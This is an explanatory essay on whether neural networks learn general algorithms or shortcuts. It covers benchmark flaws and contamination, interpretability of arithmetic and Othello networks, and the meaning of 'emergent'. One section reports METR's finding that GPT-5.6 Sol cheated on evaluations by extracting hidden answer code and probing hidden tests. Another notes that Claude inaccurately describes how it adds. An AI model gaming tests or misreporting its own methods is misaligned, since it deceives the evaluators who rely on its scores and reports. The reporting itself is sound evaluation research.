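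Engineers still make mistakes in scoring, and not all of them raise the system's score. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects. A model gets a description of a fault and the project's code, and writes a repair, which must pass tests the model can't see. OpenAI published the set in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems and removed the unsuitable ones. Companies widely used it to advertise new models, and the best score reached 80.9%.

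OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported two problems that this review had missed. OpenAI had re-examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. For example, one imported a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description didn't mention, so a model could fix the fault and still fail. Other tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

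The Decoder, a technology news site, mistakenly reported the figure as a share of the whole benchmark. The audit covered 138 of the 500 problems, which OpenAI had picked because they were hard to solve, as flawed problems are. It found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the 500, and the number among the other 362 is unknown. These flaws make models look worse than they are. If no model could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without such knowledge would be about 84%.

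The other problem was that some models had seen some of the answers in training, because the 12 projects are public and developers train models on public code. When OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies, each reproduced original repairs or exact wording from some of the problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced details of one task and its repair, including line numbers, when given only the problem's identification number. OpenAI had first become suspicious when its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced it.

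OpenAI says models are more likely to solve problems they have seen, but it did not recalculate any model's score without those problems. Its conclusion that rising scores increasingly reflect exposure to the test is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown. The Decoder points out that OpenAI may have a strategic interest in retiring a test on which competitors can look good.

### Three answers for one model

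METR, which tests AI models independently, had a different problem with scoring. It measures a model by its 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. METR estimates this from the model's successes and failures on a set of software tasks, using its estimate of how long each would take a skilled person. A two-hour horizon means the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes such a person two hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that it does not mean the model can run for two hours.

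In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software (METR, 2026). METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it submitted intermediate work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended mostly on how it treated these cheating attempts.

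| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

All three treatments have problems. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate the model, which might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting them as successes gives credit for finding the answer key, which takes skill, but not the skill METR wanted to measure. It also produces an estimate far beyond the range of the test, whose longest tasks take a person about a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several long tasks, which matter most for a capable model.

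METR considers none of the three figures reliable. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had the right to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### Why the cases do not give a rate

All of these cases became known because somebody investigated, so an engineer can't use a list of famous failures to estimate how likely a new result is to rest on an oversight. Suppose 20 of 200 impressive results rest on one. Researchers investigate the 30 most suspicious-looking results, find 15 oversights and publish only those. Every investigation a reader knows of would then have found an oversight, although the true rate is one in ten. The error can also go the other way, because the five oversights that nobody investigated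 still count as successes.

To estimate the rate, researchers would have to choose a sample of impressive results in advance and run the same checks on all of them, including the ones nobody doubts. The nearest thing among these cases is an audit of a single benchmark. In February OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. According to the news site NeuronFeed, OpenAI later examined SWE-bench Pro too and found serious flaws in about 30% of its 731 public tasks. This is a high rate for a test meant to be an improvement, but it doesn't show how many of the models' reported scores were misleading, or by how much.

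Tests on data from a new source provide another partial answer. Zech and colleagues compared a network's score at the hospitals that supplied its training data with its score elsewhere, and found a significant drop in three of five comparisons. Gwern cites a 2011 study by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros, who tested image classifiers on photographs from collections other than the one used in training. One classifier's accuracy at recognising cars fell from 57% to 36%. Performance also dropped clearly in other tests, but it did not fall close to zero for any pair of collections. These classifiers were simpler than modern networks, so the exact figures may no longer apply.

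Gwern argues that if shortcuts often made systems useless in practice, people would have plenty of real examples and would not need to repeat the tank story. This is a fair point about complete failures, which users would probably notice, but it is weaker for a system that loses only part of its ability or whose shortcut keeps working after release. For example, a pneumonia detector used only at the two hospitals that supplied its training data could keep scoring 0.931 for years.

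## What unforeseen procedures have been found inside trained networks?

Even when a network passes every check for shortcuts, its engineers may not know what it learned. The strongest evidence for higher-level logic comes from mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to recover a network's learned algorithm from its numbers. They write down the procedure they think the weights carry out, then intervene on the network to test whether it depends on that procedure. They have done this most thoroughly with very small networks, and their favourite task is modular addition.

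### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 50, the right answer is 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. After long training, it got nearly all the remaining pairs right. Memorising the training pairs can't explain this, because only about 30% of the remaining pairs were training pairs in reverse order.

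The network had learned to place the numbers around a circle and add them by rotation. Write p for the size of the clock, here 113. The network turns a number a into the angle w_k × a, where w_k = 2πk/p and k is a whole number that sets how many times the full list of numbers winds round the circle. It stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and combines the two inputs using identities from school trigonometry:

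cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

It then scores each candidate answer c as cos(w_k(a + b − c)). The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero.

For example, on a clock with five numbers, 0 to 4, and k = 1, each step is a fifth of a circle, or 72°. Adding 3 and 4 starts with their angles, 216° and 288°. Their cosines are −0.809 and 0.309, and their sines are −0.588 and −0.951. The first identity gives (−0.809 × 0.309) − (−0.588 × −0.951) = −0.809, and the second gives 0.588. These are the cosine and sine of 144°, which is two steps round the circle, matching the remainder of 2 when 7 is divided by 5. Candidate 2 therefore scores 1, while 1 and 3 score 0.31, and 0 and 4 score −0.81.

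With 113 numbers on the circle, a single value of k gives the right answer a score only slightly higher than the next-best candidate's. If k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and a candidate one away scores 0.998. The network used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and a candidate one away scores about −2.

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that almost everything in the network rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs changed. They then tested their account by intervening on the network, whose loss (a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability) was about 0.00000024. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the final scores raised the loss sharply, while deleting everything except those five lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten patterns of activity that carry the five cosines and sines from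 the last hidden layer raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.7 that comes from guessing evenly among 113 answers.

The network improved when the researchers deleted everything else, which is especially good evidence that they had found the whole method. If they had found only part of it, deleting the rest should have done some damage. A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores and had a lower loss than the network itself.

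This is higher-level logic in the sense used here, since the learned algorithm uses the circular structure of the task and works on pairs that were not in its training data. It is general only within that task, because the network has no symbol for 113 or any larger number. The algorithm was also foreseeable, because mathematicians have long known the link between this kind of addition and rotation, and an engineer building such a network by hand could have chosen it.

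### Why the ability seemed to appear suddenly

Early in training, the same network got all its training pairs right but did badly on the others. Its test accuracy rose to near 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) had reported this kind of long delay between fitting the training examples and generalising, and gave it its name. An engineer who stopped after 8,000 passes would have concluded that the network had only memorised its examples.

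Once they knew the final algorithm, Nanda and colleagues looked for it in saved copies of the network from earlier in training. They removed the five frequencies from each copy and measured how much worse it did on the training pairs. For the first 1,400 passes the network memorised, and the five frequencies played no part. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing them lowered its performance more and more, so the network was relying increasingly on rotation even for pairs it had already memorised. Test accuracy jumped only in the last phase, when the network shed what it had memorised.

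The shedding happened because the engineers had included weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights during training. Rotation needs smaller weights than a memorised table to get the same answers, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks did not grok this task. The delay disappeared when the researchers supplied enough training pairs.

Later work supports this account. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, Varma and colleagues proposed in 2023 that grokking is a competition between a part of the network that memorises and a more efficient part that generalises. They correctly predicted that a network that had generalised would lose the ability if trained further on too few examples. In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it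 on arithmetic-like tasks.

Grokking also occurs outside neural networks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression, one of the simplest methods in statistics. A late jump in test accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a system has learned anything sophisticated. In the modular addition case, the evidence came from examining the network's internals. Researchers needed to know the finished algorithm to track the network's progress towards it, so they could not have used this method to predict the jump.

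### The same task, learned differently

Networks sometimes find a method other than rotation for this task. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add on a clock with 59 numbers. Some seemed to use rotation, which the researchers called the Clock. Others placed the numbers on a circle but then took the point halfway between the two inputs, a method the researchers called the Pizza.

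On the five-number clock, 1 + 1, 0 + 2 and 3 + 4 all give 2. The midpoints of these pairs lie on one straight line through the centre of the circle, and every other answer has its own line. A network can therefore find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on, like finding which slice of a pizza an olive is on. This method is less reliable when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint falls close to the centre, where all the lines meet. In the formula, this weakness appears as a factor that multiplies every Clock score and shrinks as the inputs move apart.

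| Candidate answer | Clock, 3 + 4 | Pizza, 3 + 4 | Pizza, 0 + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | −0.65 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 2 (right) | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.65 | −0.25 |

The trained networks made up for this weakness by using several circles at once, so that a pair far apart on one circle was closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left one Pizza network with a single circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles. A Clock network with three circles got 100%. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's output scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

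The method a network learned depended largely on a design setting that controls attention, the step in which a transformer mixes information from different parts of its input. Small changes in this setting or in the network's width could switch the method. Networks using either method had perfect test scores.

Two papers from an overlapping group of researchers have since challenged the idea that these are different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that all the known solutions are versions of one strategy, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. Under that theorem, a number can be identified from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each frequency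 narrows the answer to a group of candidates that are close together on its circle, and only the right answer is in every group. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the clock size, and this fitted every type of network the researchers trained.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared 703 networks and found the supposed Clock and Pizza designs almost indistinguishable. They also found the Pizza's midpoints in the first layer of a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a Clock. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

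That conclusion may be too strong. Zhong and colleagues measured how little a network's confidence in the right answer depends on the distance between the inputs. Their Clock scored 0.85 and their Pizza 0.17. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports scores between 0.976 and 0.990 for networks trained on a clock with 31 numbers, which puts them firmly on the Clock side. However, these networks have separate weights for the two inputs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues had also tested a design like that and found that its confidence hardly depended on distance, but they don't regard it as a Clock. The two groups may therefore disagree more about what to call these networks than about how they work.

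Later research supports the finding about circles. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found rotation with a few frequencies in a recurrent network, an older design that reads its input one item at a time. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the random starting weights determine which frequencies a network uses. An engineer who knew this literature could now predict the kind of solution a network would learn, but probably not the five frequencies.

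Even this success is incomplete, since only 34.31% of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy arranged numbers in clear circles. Others arranged them along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left detailed analysis of these for later.

### A binary adder without carrying

*Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition*, by the programmer Casey Primozic, describes how a similar network with three layers and 422 parameters learned to add two eight-digit binary numbers. Primozic had wrongly expected it to imitate the circuit in a computer chip, where logic gates add one digit at a time and carry to the next. He had thought it might need eight layers to pass a carry from one end to the other.

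In the first layer, the weights roughly doubled from each binary digit to the next, and were nearly the same for both input numbers. Binary digits stand for 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so a unit with these weights adds the two numbers in a single step, up to a scale factor. Digital-to-analogue converters, the circuits that turn a stored sound file into a varying voltage for a loudspeaker, use the same doubling.

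The next step turned the total back into digits. When counting up in binary, the last digit changes at every number, the one before it at every second number, and the next at every fourth. Each digit repeats in a regular cycle, so a wave of the right length is enough to give it. The units converted the total into waves of different lengths, and the later layers combined these and sharpened them into a clear 0 or 1, without the network ever needing to carry.

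Primozic supplied an important part of the method himself, because he designed the function that the first-layer units apply to their sums, and it looks like one cycle of a flattened wave. He also nudged the weights towards round numbers during training so that he could read them. The network learned much the same method with an ordinary sine function, but he doesn't report trying a function without a wave shape. He did not test his explanation by intervening on the network, and his accuracy check covered 32,385 pairs, about half of those possible. He is probably right about the method, because the pattern in the weights is striking, but the evidence is weaker than for modular addition.

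The two tasks are more similar than they look, because Primozic's network discarded anything that overflowed eight binary digits. Its sums therefore returned to 0 after 255, like hours on a clock, and waves are a natural way to handle numbers that wrap round.

### Does Othello-GPT have a board?

Researchers agree much less about a network trained on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and all the trapped discs flip. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the whole board, and one move can change many squares.

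In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a network built like a language model, known as Othello-GPT, only on written lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or telling it that a board existed. The version that later researchers mostly studied was trained on games of random legal moves (*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, 2023), so it had no strategy to copy. Othello-GPT predicts legal moves with over 99% accuracy, and Othello has far too many possible games for it to have memorised them.

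According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a philosophical review, the model might either rely on superficial statistics about which moves tend to follow which or keep track of the board. Li and colleagues tested this by training probes, small classifiers that predict the state of each square from the model's internal activity, and the probes could recover the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* then found that a much simpler probe worked almost perfectly if it classified squares as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. This makes sense, since the player to move changes every turn and the rules are the same for both.

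A successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the model might not use it. Interventions can settle whether it does. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, changed the internal activity so that the probe would read a different board. The model then output moves that were legal on the altered board, with almost no errors. This is strong evidence that the internal board contributes to the choice of moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board from them with up to 99% accuracy. They call this considerably stronger evidence. It shows that the result isn't specific to one model, but it is weaker evidence that the models use the board.

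It is less clear how Othello-GPT works out the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the model as updating its board and then using it to predict legal moves. The model seems to make the update with many separate rules, each for a small part of the board, whereas a programmer would write one rule and apply it in every direction from the new disc. For example, if the opponent has just played on A4 when B4 is mine and C4 is theirs, one rule might change B4 to theirs. Nobody has ruled out that the model also has a compact general method. But *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), which proposes a definition of a "world model", also accepts that Othello-GPT uses various brittle heuristics, and says that the internal board explains only part of the model's behaviour.

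### Can a collection of rules of thumb be logic?

Othello-GPT can use special cases and still have higher-level logic. People adding on paper also use special cases, since they memorise a table of 100 one-digit sums and combine them with a rule for carrying. The carrying rule makes the method general because it lets people use this small table to add numbers of any length.

The modular addition networks are also made of crude parts. McCracken and colleagues found that each unit responds to a group of nearby candidates, a rule of thumb that narrows down the answer. Researchers still describe a single algorithm because one formula covers all these units, which differ only in frequency and position on the circle. Anyone who knows the formula can predict what a unit will do without examining it.

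A collection of rules is therefore closer to higher-level logic when each rule covers more inputs and when the rules follow more closely from a common principle. Othello-GPT does fairly well on the first point, since its rules feed into a shared representation of the board and together cover games the model has never seen. It does worse on the second. If it has learned the effect of trapping discs separately for different parts of the board, it can be right in one corner and wrong in another. A program with one general rule would make the same mistake in both corners. An engineer could test for this by moving or rotating a pattern and checking whether the errors change.

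The network's architecture is a reasonable explanation of why training produces many copies of a rule. The network has eight layers and no loop that would let it apply one rule to 64 squares in turn, so many copies may be close to the best it can do. An engineer who wants to know where the model will fail still has to deal with the separate copies.

A network can also use a more systematic procedure alongside its rules of thumb. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, reports that the network in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, internally represents the best future moves, and that in certain positions its choice of move depends crucially on these representations. Looking ahead is closer to a textbook algorithm, but the finding applies to some positions, and the network may still use rules of thumb in others.

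### How language models add

Large language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and researchers disagree about how they perform it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics". They classify individual units by the simple pattern each one responds to, such as results within a certain range or with particular digits. Many such units together can favour the right answer, though a single one can't add.

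In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models use something much closer to the Clock. They examined three mid-sized language models and found that each represents numbers along a helix, a circle stretched out so that it also records size. Interventions showed that the models depend on the helix for addition and subtraction. Gyges considered their account the best available. The evidence for the helix is better than the evidence for the step that rotates it, which the researchers only propose.

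The most detailed example comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. The paper examined features, patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable idea, and found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives a sum near 92. The other handles only the last digits, using what is in effect a table entry that maps "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" to "ends in 5". Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

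When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described carrying digits, as in Gyges's example. They repeated the trace on the model's answer in this conversation and found the same two paths as before. They think the model learned to add in one way and to describe addition in another, since its training text contains many explanations of how to carry. Anthropic was studying its own product, but the finding does not make that product look better.

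The table entry for 6 and 9 also works outside arithmetic problems. The researchers found it active in a list of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict the end of an observation that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Each volume's year is 1959 plus its number, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9, the model's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

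This reuse is a good reason to count the model's method as partly higher-level logic, because a shortcut tied to the wording of arithmetic questions would not help with star tables and citations. Nobody designed a feature for adding last digits. The last-digit table also works for numbers of any size. The path that estimates size looks less general, because it uses features for particular regions, such as "near 36 plus near 60", and larger numbers would presumably need more of them. The researchers chose examples on which their tracing method worked, so the model may use other methods for other sums.

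The helix and the bag of heuristics may be more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. A number's last digit corresponds to its position on a circle with ten places, and the "ends in 5" feature marks one of those places. Combining that feature with "near 92" also resembles the strategy McCracken and colleagues describe, in which several partial clues leave one candidate.

The two accounts still predict different results when part of the model is damaged. If a model looks up last digits in a table, damaging the entry for 6 and 9 should cause errors in sums of numbers with those endings but not in sums of numbers ending in 7 and 8, even though both sums end in 5. If it rotates a circle, damaging the rotation should cause errors across many endings. The experiment with the *Polymer* citation suggests that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a table. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied different models, which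 may have learned to add differently, as small networks with perfect scores on the same task sometimes do.

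## Does calling an ability emergent explain it?

Researchers often use the word "emergent" for procedures that nobody designed. Li and colleagues put it in the title of their Othello paper, and Nasr and colleagues wrote that number detectors "spontaneously emerge" in an image network. Li and colleagues used the word only as a label, but other writers use it as if it explained why a network can do something.

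### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *The Futility of Emergence* (2007) that calling something emergent does not explain it. He compared emergence to two older ideas that people had used in place of explanations: phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, and vitalism, the theory that a special force animates living things.

He accepts saying that one thing "emerges from" another if a specific model follows. For example, chemistry arises from interactions between atoms, and physicists have a theory of those interactions that is detailed enough to check. He objects when people offer a sentence such as "Intelligence is an emergent phenomenon" as a complete answer, because accepting it doesn't help anyone predict anything new about minds.

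Yudkowsky suggests deleting "emergent" from a sentence to see whether the meaning changes, or replacing it with "magic". "The network's ability to add is an emergent property of its weights" means the same without "emergent". But "The network's ability to add emerges from units that turn numbers into angles at five frequencies" implies that removing those frequencies should destroy the ability, and that removing everything else should not. Nanda and colleagues confirmed both predictions.

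On its own, the word "emergent" fits every outcome. If the network had failed to add, one could have said just as easily that the failure emerged from its weights. Such a claim has a likelihood ratio of 1, so no result counts for or against it. Yudkowsky adds that the usual definition of emergence, high-level behaviour arising from many low-level elements, covers everything larger than a quark. That includes a market crash, but calling a crash emergent doesn't help anyone understand it.

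### What the word can rule out

Many readers replied that they had never taken "emergent" for an explanation. They used it to classify explanations, and not every explanation qualifies. Calling the order in a beehive emergent means that the queen doesn't direct it, and prices in a free market are emergent because no office sets them. A traffic jam can be emergent too, if it forms on an open road because many drivers brake when the car ahead slows down, but a jam behind a ten-car pile-up has a simple cause in one place.

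In this sense, calling a neural network's ability emergent means that no engineer chose the method. That distinguishes the modular-addition network from a hand-written program, but it doesn't show whether an ability comes from higher-level logic or from something the engineers overlooked. Nobody designed the pneumonia network to recognise hospitals, so its shortcut was as emergent as the modular-addition network's rotation.

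Yudkowsky challenged his critics to say what isn't emergent. When one reader offered superconductivity as an example of emergence, another answered that the lack of superconductivity would qualify too. A third pointed out that a non-superconducting material is made of smaller pieces that don't superconduct either, so nothing new appears in the whole.

Jed Harris, another reader, proposed that a property of a large collection is emergent if it is robust, meaning that it survives local disturbances. A traffic jam persists when one car leaves it, whereas a computer program may stop working if someone changes one character. This criterion excludes some things that nobody designed. An automatic search produced Thompson's tone-detecting circuit, but holding a single cell constant could severely impair it.

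Another proposal was to call a system emergent if a description much shorter than the list of its parts approximates it well. The reader who suggested it measured length by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. Flowing water qualifies, because a few equations describe it without mentioning molecules. Unfortunately, a brick wall also qualifies, because "this brick, repeated in rows" is much shorter than a list that describes each of 10,000 identical bricks separately.

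A more serious objection is that people often want to use "emergent" for the opposite case. One reader thought it a useful label for things like the weather, which simple models predict badly. People who use the word this way would say the modular-addition network stopped being emergent when researchers found the formula, while others would call it emergent because five cosines summarise it.

Yudkowsky asked whether emergence belongs to the thing itself or to someone's perspective on it, and if the latter, whether that perspective consists of knowledge or ignorance. Emergence is a kind of knowledge in the proposal about short descriptions but a kind of ignorance in the weather example. Readers who see the word in a paper on neural networks need to know which sense applies.

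People still disagree about whether Yudkowsky was criticising a view that anyone actually holds. In the discussion of *Emergence Spirals*, an essay defending the word 18 years later, one reader searched for "the power of emergence". The first page of results included writers who attributed powers to emergence itself. Another reader objected that such a search will always find bad examples, and that Yudkowsky should have addressed the idea's best defenders.

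### More is different

The best-known defence, the physicist Philip Anderson's "More Is Different" (1972), is much older than the essay. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could reconstruct the rest of science from them. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) take his "different" to mean new variables and new rules that work on a larger scale. For example, tracking a fluid molecule by molecule requires the position and momentum of each one. Fluid dynamics instead predicts the flow from bulk quantities such as total mass and pressure, without reference to individual molecules.

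In *Emergence*, a review covering fields from physics to sociology, McKenzie (2025) defines emergence by novelty, such as the shininess of a piece of gold, which a single gold atom lacks. McKenzie also lists characteristics that people associate with emergence, including unpredictability, irreducibility and sudden change, and says that nobody has established whether any of them is necessary or sufficient for novelty. Many writers on language models nevertheless define emergence by suddenness.

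The philosopher Mark Bedau gave unpredictability a more exact meaning in 1997. He called a property of a whole weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and their rules, but people can derive it only by simulating the system. A standard illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off at each step according to how many of their neighbours are on. One pattern of five cells keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles down. The rules determine that number, but people found it by running the simulation.

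A strongly emergent property would not follow from a system's parts and rules, even in principle. Some philosophers think consciousness is like this. Strong emergence isn't a plausible account of a network's outputs, because a computer calculates each one from the weights and the input, and anyone who has the weights can repeat the calculation.

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, conflates irreducibility with unpredictability in practice. He calls emergent phenomena "a new order of existence" and says networks have abilities that cannot be reduced to the behaviour of their neurons. But his evidence is mostly about what people can predict. He cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing one starting weight by about 0.0000000001 could have the same effect as replacing all the starting weights with new random values.

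That is a good reason to doubt that anyone could predict exactly which weights a training run will produce, but it doesn't explain why the finished network can add. Havlík also suggests that the combined contributions of individual neurons may explain why a network suddenly becomes able to solve a type of mathematical problem. Yudkowsky's objection applies here, because a network's failure to solve the problem would also result from the combined contributions of its neurons.

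### A definition that requires evidence

Krakauer and colleagues want to reserve the term "emergent" for successful performance accompanied by new, compressed representations inside the network. A high score or a sudden rise in scores would not be enough. Researchers would have to find a small set of internal variables and show that these predict the model's behaviour without reference to individual weights.

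Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and expect at least some of them to hold:

- The system takes on a new internal organisation as it grows, and a simpler description then fits it.
- It changes rapidly at some point, as in a phase transition.
- It uses compressed representations of its data.
- It discovers a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities.
- It can use what it learned on one task to solve different ones.

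They ask for this evidence because a trained network differs from a fluid. Water molecules are all alike and follow simple rules, so the complexity of the flow comes from their interactions. Training a language model adjusts each weight individually to fit a huge body of text that already contains facts and rules, so an ability may have come from the text, with no new organisation inside the network.

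The modular-addition network meets much of this standard, since it relies on five frequencies that form a compact alphabet. However, Krakauer and colleagues also say that one would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it. Read strictly, that remark would exclude this network, which engineers trained on exactly the task it performs. It would also exclude almost everything else that training produces, so the five conditions are a better guide.

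Krakauer and colleagues treat Othello-GPT as a possible case of emergence, but they caution that its internal board may be a bag of heuristics and that there was only weak evidence that the model uses it. Baldwin's interventions largely answer the second objection, but not the first. Krakauer and colleagues reject double descent as a case of emergence. In double descent, a network's test errors fall, rise and fall again as it gets larger, but linear regression can show the same pattern, just as it can show grokking.

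Krakauer and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergence in language models is suggestive but incomplete. They also separate emergent capability from emergent intelligence, which they define as using compact ideas to solve a broad range of problems. A calculator has many efficient functions and beats people at arithmetic, but it can't modify those functions to solve a new kind of problem. They think language models may turn out to be more like vast collections of calculators. This comparison is about how a model gets its scores, so better scores alone would not refute it.

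### Abilities that only larger models have

Most AI researchers use a simpler definition from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph of score against model size, the score stays near chance up to a certain size and then rises well above it.

On one set of arithmetic problems, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when scores began to climb. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the first GPT-3 model to do clearly better than guessing had 175 billion parameters. Some techniques also start to help only in large models. Prompting a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer improved results on mathematical word problems only at around 100 billion parameters.

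Wei and colleagues describe a case where researchers drew the wrong lesson from a failure. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its makers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be responsible. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later scored well above guessing without the major design changes GPT-3's makers had proposed.

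The model size at which an ability appears can vary. Gopher and Chinchilla both did better than guessing on the MMLU benchmark after a similar amount of training computation, but Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla only 70 billion. Better training data can also give a smaller model an ability.

This definition doesn't refer to what happens inside a network, so whether an ability counts as emergent can depend on whether this definition or one of the others is used. The modular-addition network shows how much the definitions differ.

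| Sense of "emergent" | What it requires | Does the network's way of adding qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | The whole has a property that its parts lack | Yes, since no single unit gives the answer |
| Weak emergence | People can derive the property only by simulation | No longer, since researchers found a formula |
| Strong emergence | The property does not follow from the parts even in principle | No |
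| Compressed representation | Success joined to new, compact internal variables | Probably |
| Emergent ability | Smaller models lack the ability and larger ones have it | Unknown without networks of several sizes |

Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence doesn't by itself rule out predicting emergent abilities by extrapolating from smaller models, although they infer that it does. A kettle is silent at 90°C, but anyone with a thermometer can predict when it will whistle. Similarly, an ability may seem to appear suddenly because researchers measured the wrong thing in smaller models.

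### How a scoring rule can make a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that this is what happened. Language models produce text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. Many tests score answers by exact match, which gives credit only if every token in the answer is right.

Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of getting all ten right is p¹⁰, and the average number of correct tokens is 10p.

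| Accuracy per token | Average number of tokens right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.9 to 0.99 adds less than one correct token to the average ten-token answer, but it raises the exact-match score by 55 percentage points. A model that gets half its tokens right may appear to have no ability, because it has about a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 such questions.

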